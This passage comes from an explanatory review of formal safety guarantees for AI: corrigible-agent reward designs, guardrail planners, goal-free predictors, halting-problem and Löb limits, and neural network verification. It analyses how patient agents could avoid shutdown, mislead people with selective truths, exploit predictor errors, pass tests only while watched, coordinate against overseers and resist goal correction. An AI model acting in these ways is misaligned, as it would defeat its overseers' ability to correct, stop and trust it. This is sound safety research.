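- U₂, access to the switch, is 0 if the agent leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, and falls to −1 as it changes that likelihood.
- U₃, truthfulness, is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
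- U₄, caution, is a version of the attainable-utility penalty, between −1 and 0.
- U₅, usefulness, is the value of the task, between −B and B.

Nayebi proves that, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, an agent following the best policy in a single round always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible. It tries to be useful only after meeting these requirements. The proof shows that replacing any bad choice with a good one always raises the score.

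For example, let B = 1, let the weights be 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, and suppose that any impact at all brings the full penalty of −1. An agent that acts without asking scores at most −10 + 5 + 1 = −4, even if it tells the truth and does the task perfectly. An agent that waits scores at least 10 − 5 − 4 − 1 = 0, even if it lies, has a high impact and does the task as badly as possible. So waiting scores at least 4 more than acting without asking. By similar arguments, telling the truth scores at least 4 more than lying, and having a low impact scores at least 2 more than having a high one.

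The margins also limit how much damage errors can do. Let ε_model be the largest error in the agent's learned version of U, and let ε_ctrl be how far its policy falls short of the best possible expected score. The probability that it acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the three margins. In the example, the second factor is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 5%. That would still allow about 50 failures in a thousand decisions.

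Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. A learned reward that is exact in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and wrong by 10 in the other has a mean-squared error of only 0.01. But its largest error is 10, so the bound on the probability of failure is at least 40, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Testing can estimate the average error but cannot rule out a large error in a rare case.

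### How much the reward for deference assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive deference from a different goal, serving a person whose wishes the robot doesn't fully know. Nayebi's agent defers because U₁ rewards deference and has the largest weight. In effect, the theorem's main clause is that an agent will ask permission if asking is worth more to it than everything else combined. The switch is safe for a similar reason, since in this model the agent always waits and waiting never disables the switch.

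The theorem still shows how large the weights must be, and the agent defers however often people make mistakes, unlike the robot in the off-switch game. But an agent that defers can still do harm if people approve the wrong actions. In Nayebi's example, an action does 2 units of harm, while shutting down would do 1. If the person approves everything, the agent asks for approval and then takes the more harmful action. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on average therefore assumes that they switch the agent off whenever, given what they know, its action would be worse than shutdown.

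The agent can also influence those people to some extent. Once it satisfies the first four parts, it picks whichever true message makes its task most likely to go well, given how the person will respond. The purchasing agent could truthfully tell the customer that a new file format saves money, without adding that only the agent can read it. Nayebi recognises that a true message can leave out something crucial and relies on the caution term to prevent this, but that protection again depends on the choice of auxiliary goals.

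Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds, but under much stronger assumptions. Each margin must be larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the largest score possible in one round and γ again measures the agent's patience. The required order and spacing of the weights make S more than five times the smallest margin, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/11. At that level, a reward three rounds ahead counts for less than a thousandth as much as an immediate one. In an appendix, Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3, but considers the effect of raising only one weight at a time. Nayebi also suggests clipping the rewards when agents are more patient. If all rewards then lie between −M and M, one round can gain at most 2M while later rounds could lose 2Mγ/(1 − γ), so this argument still fails once γ reaches 1/2.

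The reward for deference can give a patient agent with this design another good reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the customer will switch the purchasing agent off the next time it asks for approval. With the weights above, and leaving the task aside, acting without asking lowers its reward by at most 30 (20 for deference, 6 for the switch and 4 for impact). But if the agent stays on and people approve its later proposals, it receives 10 for deference in every later round, for a discounted total of 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90. Once it is off, it receives nothing for waiting.

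The designer could keep rewarding the agent after a person switches it off, but would then have to set the reward so that the agent doesn't try to provoke a shutdown, which is the balancing problem Soares and colleagues described. In Turner and colleagues' result, the tendency to avoid shutdown is strongest when the agent is patient, so the multi-round theorem doesn't cover the agents for which it would be most useful.

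Its error bound also weakens quickly because it includes the sum of 1/γᵗ over all rounds, which is about 5 × 10¹¹ for ten rounds and γ = 0.05. The bound is far above 1 unless the errors are almost zero. A separate bound on the gradual erosion of human control never falls below 95% for ten rounds, even if the agent commits none of the failures.

The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot rewrite its own reward. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi hard-codes the five values and adds a penalty for changing them or getting someone else to change them. Someone could still hack the agent, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide for every hacked agent whether it will ever misbehave.

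### Guardrails and goal-free predictors

In the lecture slides for *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) proposes an architecture intended to keep AI systems under control. The system uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions, and searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. A task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and fixed "guardrail" costs penalise unsafe states at any step. LeCun says guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

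The slides contain no theorem, but a simple one follows if the planner adds the costs together. Suppose the task cost always lies between 0 and T, any predicted violation costs at least G, and at least one plan has no predicted violation. That plan costs at most T, so if G is greater than T, the cheapest plan has no predicted violation. But if failing at the task costs 100 and resisting shutdown costs 50, the planner may resist. The weights matter for the same reason in Nayebi's design.

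The planner may not find the lowest-cost plan, especially if it uses gradient-based search, one of the methods LeCun lists. A designer could make it reject any plan with a predicted violation, whether or not that plan has the lowest cost, but this does not help if the prediction is wrong. A planner that compares thousands of plans may settle on one whose cost the world model has underestimated, because that error makes the plan look good. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. He proposes aligning such systems with human goals through trial and error in sandboxes, and compares designing their objectives to making laws.

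Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is designed to have no goals. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes it as a non-agentic system that works only as a world model, and suggests using such systems as impartial checks on high-stakes actions. A Scientist AI could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and a simple program could block the action if the estimate was too high. Because the Scientist AI does not choose actions to reach a goal, the usual argument that an AI would avoid shutdown doesn't apply to it.

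If the gate blocks every action with an estimated risk above 1 in 10,000, and the estimates are never too low by more than another 1 in 10,000, each approved action has a risk of at most 2 in 10,000. The chance of harm over a thousand such actions is at most 20%. This calculation requires the limit on the predictor's error to hold for the actions the agent proposes. An agent that submits thousands of plans can find the few whose risk the predictor underestimates, just as LeCun's planner can.

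Nayebi describes the basic record kept by a 2024 version of Bengio's proposal as a finite list of Bayesian updates, which are revisions of probabilities based on evidence. A program can replay that list and confirm that each update follows from the evidence by the rules of probability. Replaying the list cannot confirm that the predictor started with a suitable set of hypotheses or that its evidence was representative.

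The two proposals also differ in what a single mistake can do. In LeCun's architecture, the same world model finds the plan and predicts whether it breaks a guardrail, so one error can make a dangerous plan look both effective and safe. A separate predictor might catch the error, unless it learned the same mistake from the same data. But the separation between predicting and acting is easy to lose. If someone asks the predictor which of a million actions is most likely to increase a company's profits, and a program carries out the top answer, the combined system pursues a goal. It could choose the purchasing agent's lock-in even though the predictor itself has no goal.

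### From the design to the machine

Dennis and colleagues' model checker checks the agent's program itself, which leaves little room for the machine's decisions to depart from the design. The other proofs assume an agent that maximises a certain quantity or predicts with a certain accuracy. If a developer trains a neural network to be that agent, someone must also show that the network meets the assumption.

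Nayebi suggests ways to measure each part of the reward in current language models. For deference, developers could use the probability that the model assigns to a signal to stop. For truthfulness, they could check its statements against sources and use test questions. These are reasonable training signals, but a network trained on them need not maximise the sum in the theorem, because training does not determine what it does in situations it never encountered. According to *The Veto Variable*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that rewarding deference and penalising the avoidance of shutdown could make corrigibility a stable result of training. This prediction is plausible but would need its own evidence.

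Conitzer's theorem depends on the same step. He worries that a system might be able to escape the inner sandbox but, for some reason, not press the switch at once. A system that has learned a slightly different goal, such as pressing the switch only when a developer is watching, may pass every test in the sandbox, but the theorem, though still correct, would not apply to it.

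## What do the limits of computation and logic rule out?

No program can read an AI system's code and determine, in every case, whether the system will ever seize control, for reasons that go back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. But this limit applies to methods that must work for every program, and a developer may need a proof for only one.

### Why no algorithm can judge every program

Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts or runs for ever. Suppose there were such an algorithm, D. Someone could then write a program, G, that reads any program's code and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G then does the opposite, running for ever if D's answer is yes and halting if it is no. When G is given its own code, it halts exactly when D's answer is that it doesn't, so D is wrong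 about G.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this result to show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs T on I without affecting anything outside the computer.
2. If T halts, it seizes control of a power grid.

The new program is safe exactly when T never halts on I. A checker that judged every program correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This argument requires only one action that clearly counts as seeking dominance, not a full definition of dominance.

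Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for any such property of a program, which is too broad, because an algorithm can decide many properties of a program's text. For example, it can check whether the code contains an instruction to request a server. If the language has no other way to request one, a program without that instruction will never do so. A designer can therefore guarantee some of a program's behaviour by restricting its text.

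Even tiny programs can be hard to analyze. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. In 2016, about forty candidates with only five internal states remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. No single algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size, but people can still prove what particular programs do.

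### What evidence can confirm

A checker might do better if it had unlimited time and did not always have to reach a verdict. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studied such a gatekeeper, which reads a program's code and accepts or rejects the program only on the basis of a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a simple program can check. For each of three rules, the table shows whether some system of certificates could cover every violation or every case of compliance.

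| Rule | Every violation | Every case of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program performs a forbidden action, a record of its run up to that point proves the violation. A program that runs another program, T, and then seizes the power grid is safe only if T never halts. Certifying it therefore requires a proof that T never halts, and no system of certificates can provide one for every T that runs forever. The third rule requires that every request eventually get an answer. No finite record can show whether a program will follow this rule, because an unanswered request may still get an answer later, and a hundred answered requests do not show that the next one will.

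The wording of a rule therefore affects whether a violation can be proved. "Never disable the off switch" is a prohibition, so a finite record can prove that an agent broke it. "Hand back the servers when the company asks" resembles the third rule, because an agent that still has them may be about to return them. "Hand them back within an hour" is better, since an agent that still has the servers an hour after the request has broken the rule. Even with the deadline, no system of certificates covers every program that complies.

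Pérez-Acle also gives an example of a short, readable program that nobody can currently prove safe or unsafe. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, states that no such number exists. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, but a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture.

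### Time limits and hard cases

A checker can decide whether a program performs a forbidden action in its first N steps by running it for N steps in a sealed environment. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be much faster than this and still be right about every program. The proof uses a program that contains a copy of the checker and can reconstruct its own code. It runs the checker on itself, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the checker finishes early enough to leave time for the action within the N steps, its verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about N steps on this program, up to a constant factor. The program can be short even when N is large, because writing down a limit of a trillion steps takes only about forty bits.

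Such programs seem to be rare among randomly generated ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, between 4 and 24 instructions long, and found that about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, but a test of 32 steps missed only 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These figures leave out programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine, which may include some of the hardest. Still, they support the conclusion that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical.

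However, AI systems are not random programs. If a developer discards every candidate that misbehaves in the first thousand steps, any that misbehave only later will survive. Selection can produce this result without any intention to deceive. Ofria's evolving programs, for example, copied themselves slowly only while he tested them. An AI system that writes code and understands the checker could also deliberately write a program that is hard to check. So the random programs are good evidence only about code that nobody has selected or written to pass the check.

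### Agents that someone has modified

Nayebi applies the halting argument to the corrigible agent with five ranked rewards. If an attacker can overwrite those rewards, the modified agent could be any program, such as one that stays idle while running a program T and takes a catastrophic action if T halts. Deciding whether the agent will ever misbehave is therefore as hard as the halting problem. Nayebi also considers oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. Access to the method's results does not remove the difficulty, because the same argument works for agents that can also use those results.

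Nayebi makes an exception for verifiers that check only a fixed number of steps, which may grow only modestly with the size of the agent's description. In that case, Nayebi states, a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero. The proof does not establish this, because its algorithm runs the agent many times, adds some noise to protect privacy, and declares the agent safe if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below 1/4. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would almost always pass.

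Running an agent more times would not prove that it will never misbehave. Suppose an agent guesses the solution to a puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. The probability of misbehaviour is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to tell whether that probability is zero would also quickly tell us whether any such puzzle can be solved. Nobody knows a fast way to do this, and whether one exists is closely related to the open problem of P versus NP.

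Sampling still supports a weaker claim. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below 1 in 1,000. Nayebi recommends statistical guarantees, along with layers of detection and response. The other option is to allow only agents from a class for which the question is decidable, but Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept this restriction.

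### Systems designed for verification

Omohundro proposes that restriction. In the debate over Andrew Dickson's critique of provable safety, Omohundro answered the halting argument by saying that engineers do not need to verify software in general, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. A gatekeeper can then reject any program that comes without a proof. It would also reject Nayebi's hacked agent, unless the attacker had hacked the gatekeeper too.

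This reply is correct, and engineers already work this way. The Linux operating system has a verifier that admits certain extension programs only if it can prove them safe. It wrongly rejects some safe programs, but this means it doesn't have to settle every case. According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper generally needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no program it must refuse, and it doesn't matter how it treats the rest. It would reject the Goldbach program, which few users would need.

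Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible, but their conclusion depends on a strict definition of containment. Under this definition, a control strategy must stop the system from acting when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A gatekeeper that blocks a few harmless actions does not meet the definition, although it might prevent every harmful one.

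They also argue that restricting the class of programs would not help, because a superintelligent machine must be able to run any computation. But a proof about a machine's actions can hold no matter what the machine computes. Suppose the server agent runs an arbitrary program to decide when to request a server, but still checks that it holds fewer than ten before each request. The induction given at the beginning still works. If the arbitrary program never halts, the agent waits forever and the number of servers it holds stays the same.

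Alfonseca and colleagues make a better point when they doubt that programs simple enough to verify could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Whether they are right depends on how much of a useful system's work can be done under a restriction that engineers have verified, and the halting problem does not settle that.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

In the same debate, Omohundro also made the stronger claim that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. This is false for programs with unlimited memory and time, and one of Pérez-Acle's constructions is a counterexample.

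For any proof checker that never certifies an unsafe program, there is a safe program that it cannot certify. This program, q, searches all possible proofs for one that the checker accepts as showing that q will never seize control. If q finds one, it seizes control. No such proof can exist, because q would find it and the checker would have certified an unsafe program. So q searches forever and never does any harm, but the checker will never accept a proof that q is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was less than a thousand characters longer than its checker.

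The completeness theorem still holds, but it guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every model of the axioms, meaning every structure that satisfies them. The usual axioms of arithmetic have unintended models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In some of these models, q finds a proof at a step numbered by one of the extra numbers, which a real computer never reaches. The statement that q never seizes control is therefore true of every real run but not in every model, so the completeness theorem does not guarantee a proof of it. More generally, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements about ordinary numbers without a proof.

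The argument that q is safe is a proof, but it assumes that the checker never certifies an unsafe program. Adding this assumption as an axiom gives a stronger system that can prove q is safe, but a checker for that system would have its own version of q.

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that real computers have only finitely many states, which in principle avoids the problem of undecidability. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it runs for that many steps without outside input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there. If it has not seized control by then, it never will, and the record of its run proves this. But even one kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, so the record could have 2^8192 steps, a number with 2,467 digits.

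A finite machine that is safe in every case its description allows can therefore be proved safe, but the proof may be far too long to write. Short proofs usually depend on regularity in the design, such as the restriction that keeps the server agent at ten. This dependence supports Omohundro's advice to design systems for verification better than the completeness theorem does.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

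A proof about a program may no longer apply if the program can change its own code. The server agent could delete its restriction, or write a new agent without one. To rule this out, the proof must also cover every later version.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2008 that an AI system could keep its goals through many rewrites by proving each one correct before making it. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* compares this to chip design. A chip with millions of transistors must not contain errors, so people work out the overall argument and computers verify the steps. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI system might do both when it modifies itself.

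Proof is attractive here because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, a million rewrites have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once. One sound checker can protect every rewrite, so the risk need not grow with the number of rewrites. Some risk remains, because the checker or the specification could be wrong.

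Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, applies proof to self-improvement in general. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. While its current program runs, another part of the machine searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine switches. The comparison accounts for better rewrites the machine might find later, so the machine does not accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one.

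The Gödel machine is no safer than its axioms and its utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents that rely on proof must assume prior probabilities for their environment, so their proofs about it are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection is fair for predictions about the world, but a proof that new code still contains an old restriction needs no such probabilities. The Gödel machine also misses improvements that it cannot prove, a problem the Darwin Gödel Machine avoided by using tests instead of proofs.

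### Löb's theorem

There is a further difficulty if the new program also chooses its actions by finding proofs. Suppose agent A acts only when it has a proof, in some proof system T, that the action is safe. A is considering replacing itself with a faster agent B that follows the same rule. A may be unable to approve the replacement, even though it seems harmless.

A usually cannot work out in advance everything B will do, and it would have little need for B if it could. It therefore has to reason about B in general terms, which *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls Vingean reflection. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its exact moves but had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

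What A does know is that B takes an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that everything B does will be safe, A needs T to prove the following for every possible action:

*If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.*

T cannot prove the general principle that any action it proves safe is in fact safe, unless it proves every action safe, including plainly dangerous ones. This follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T proves φ. So if T is consistent and proves that even one action is unsafe, it cannot prove the principle for that action, however obvious the principle looks to anyone who trusts T. A therefore has no general justification for trusting B's proofs, although B uses the same standard of proof.

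The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement L that refers to itself. In T, L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians can construct such a statement in any system that includes basic arithmetic. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". The argument then goes as follows:

1. If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent statement "if T proves L, then φ". It can verify its own proof of L as well, so it proves "T proves L". Putting these together, T proves φ.
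2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Combining this with the initial assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By step 1, T proves φ.

When φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the statement "if T proves φ, then φ" means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

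One remedy is to give B a weaker proof system. If A's system includes an axiom that T is sound, A can approve a successor that uses T alone, but that successor can approve only agents with still weaker systems. An agent that starts with three such axioms stacked on top of T can hand over to three successors in turn before the extra axioms run out. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls this loss of strength the Löbian obstacle.

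### When a successor's proofs don't matter

Some safe rewrites are possible despite the obstacle. Suppose the server agent wants to replace its method for predicting its workload. It can check that the new code still requests servers only when the agent holds fewer than ten, and then repeat the induction. The result holds even if everything the new agent believes about its work is wrong. A faces the obstacle only when B's safety depends on reasoning that B has yet to do, such as judging for itself which purchases are safe.

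*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests keeping that reasoning away from action. The second agent could serve only as a theorem-proving assistant, or the machine could be allowed to rewrite only parts of its code. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI may write code and proofs, but not the proof checker, has a similar effect. The checker examines each proof as it arrives, so the earlier agent does not need to approve all later agents in advance. People still have to trust the checker and its axioms, but they can do so without proving the axioms sound from within the same system.

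A fixed checker also has a drawback, because the system cannot adopt stronger axioms or a better checking method without outside approval. That restriction could be an advantage if the system might seek power.

### Attempts to get round the obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that could approve successors very similar to themselves without growing weaker. They called such agents "tiling" because the same design repeats in each generation. They found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving power.

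In one of these, called parametric polymorphism, the agents' reasoning depends on a number κ whose value is never specified. Roughly, each agent trusts proofs up to a depth κ, and each handover uses up one level. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an online discussion, explains that the chain need not stop after κ handovers, because an agent never learns anything about κ and can always approve another agent like itself. This formal device avoids the obstacle, but it is less clear why a real agent should base its trust on a number with no specified value.

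Unlimited trust in a successor can also go wrong. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but may wait if it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed. If every agent fully trusts an identical successor, each can leave the job to the next, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. In the server example, a series of agents could all promise to hand the servers back eventually without any of them doing it. If there were a deadline, the last agent before it could no longer leave the job to another.

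Fallenstein and Soares (2015) reviewed this work for MIRI in *Vingean Reflection*. They considered agents that rely on proofs the best available formal model of how a system might reason about more intelligent successors, but thought real systems were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

Limiting the length of proofs does not avoid Löb's theorem, because a version of it holds for bounded proofs too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses that version to study two identical programs that can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is large enough, both find a proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem therefore lets these programs trust each other, although it prevents A from trusting B. This is because finding a proof of cooperation causes a program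 to cooperate, whereas proving that an action is safe does not make it safe. AI agents that could read each other's code might use the same method to coordinate against the people overseeing them.

Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. It proposes two new logics that avoid this inconsistency.

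Agents that reason with probabilities may also avoid the obstacle, since Löb's theorem does not apply to them in the same way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its entire policy in advance, and its utility depends only on its behaviour, not on how that behaviour came about. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equivalent without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

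Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because it avoids the problem of trust. An agent that has chosen everything in advance has no unpredictable successor to trust. They also prove a version for agents that make one decision at a time, but it assumes that those decisions fit together well. They describe this as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" by the agent that its own decisions are good. Under both results, the agent may still modify itself when it is indifferent to doing so.

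Even a complete solution would only preserve the properties an agent already has. An agent whose policy is to keep other people's servers could pass that policy on to every successor, with a proof at each step. If the agent's goal is wrong, a strong tendency to preserve it could make the agent resist correction, as Omohundro predicted of goal-directed systems. Demski and colleagues therefore want to extend the theory of trust to the people who might modify an agent, so that it has no incentive to interfere when they change its goals or shut it down.

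## Can a trained neural network be proved free of power-seeking?

A neural network performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps on each input, so the halting problem does not arise for a single output. If someone can write a property as limits on the network's inputs and outputs, a computer can in principle determine whether the network satisfies it. In practice the computation may take far too long, and nobody knows how to write power-seeking in that form.

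### Bounding a small network

Networks consist of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by learned parameters, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two neurons and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

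Suppose a negative output y would make the system do something unsafe, so the specification is that y ≥ 0 for all allowed inputs. Testing cannot cover every allowed input because there are infinitely many.

The quickest method finds a range for each neuron separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the first neuron's output. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is true but too weak to prove the specification. y could reach −1 only if x₁ were 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second at the same time.

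A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for the second neuron gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ ≥ 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.

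The first neuron needs no split because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The best current verifiers combine these methods. They compute straight-line bounds, split a neuron into two cases if the bounds are inconclusive, and compute new bounds for each case.

### How the cases multiply

If the bounds leave n neurons undecided, a verifier may have to consider 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU neurons, which gives up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

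Their program avoided nearly all of these cases. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a certain threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Checking it still took about 110 hours of computing for 41 of the networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The program also found an input that violated another property, confirming a fault that had appeared in simulations.

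Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem of deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network. But a fast method of finding such inputs for every ReLU network would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ then becomes

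1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total n. A few extra neurons force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.

Stronger claims about how long verification must take relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Those claims have lost their support, but NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis. A method that is faster than exponential can also still be too slow to use. A running time of 2^(n/log₂ n) is less than exponential, but for a million variables it is about 2^50,000 steps.

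NP-completeness is a statement about all networks, so like the halting problem it does not rule out a quick proof for a particular one.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier must either show that the property holds or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It showed that the property held in 1,982 of them and found violations in the other 1,182.

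The same program won the previous year with 2,575 solved problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The two totals are not directly comparable, because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24. Verification has clearly progressed since *Reluplex*, however. The 2026 competition set a limit of under two minutes for each of the ACAS Xu properties, some of which had originally taken days to check.

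Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

Verifiers can make mistakes. One established tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Tools must supply the input that causes any violation they report, but they do not have to supply a proof when they report that a property holds. A false report of safety can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require these proofs, which a small, separate program could check.

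Rounding creates another gap, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers as they run a network. For an input very close to the boundary of a property, the network can satisfy the property on one machine and violate it on another.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open language model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models also use the transformer architecture, which is harder to verify than simpler designs. The competition's two image-classifying transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because the researchers who proposed them deliberately made them small.

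A verifier has to cover every allowed input, which adds to the difficulty created by the network's parameters. Some of the VGG-16 problems let a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary.

Making a network larger can make it harder to verify, even when developers train it to be verifiable. In one set of problems from the competition, the networks classify small photographs, and the property to prove is that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its full range. Widening one network raised its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 83.5% to 85.4%. But the share of photographs for which α,β-CROWN could prove the property fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and the share it could not settle within 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

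### Regions of numbers and what they mean

The other problem is deciding what to verify, and faster computers would not solve it. All these properties describe regions of numbers. One ACAS Xu property is that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching fast. The proof is useful because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers know what that region of inputs means.

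A developer could write a similar property for a small network that controls the server agent. Suppose one input is 1 when the shutdown signal is on, and one output is the score for obeying. The property is that obeying gets the highest score whenever that input is 1. There are only 33 combinations of server count and waiting work, so a computer could run the network on all of them with the signal on. Training could not distinguish the 2^33 policies that differ only in their response to the signal, but only the one that always obeys would pass this check.

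Verifiers can also prove some properties of behaviour over time. One set of problems in the 2026 competition combines a network with a model of the system it controls. The verifier checks that no state in a region breaks the safety rule, and that every state in the region leads to another state in the region. This is the same induction used in the server agent example. But these systems have only two to six variables, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

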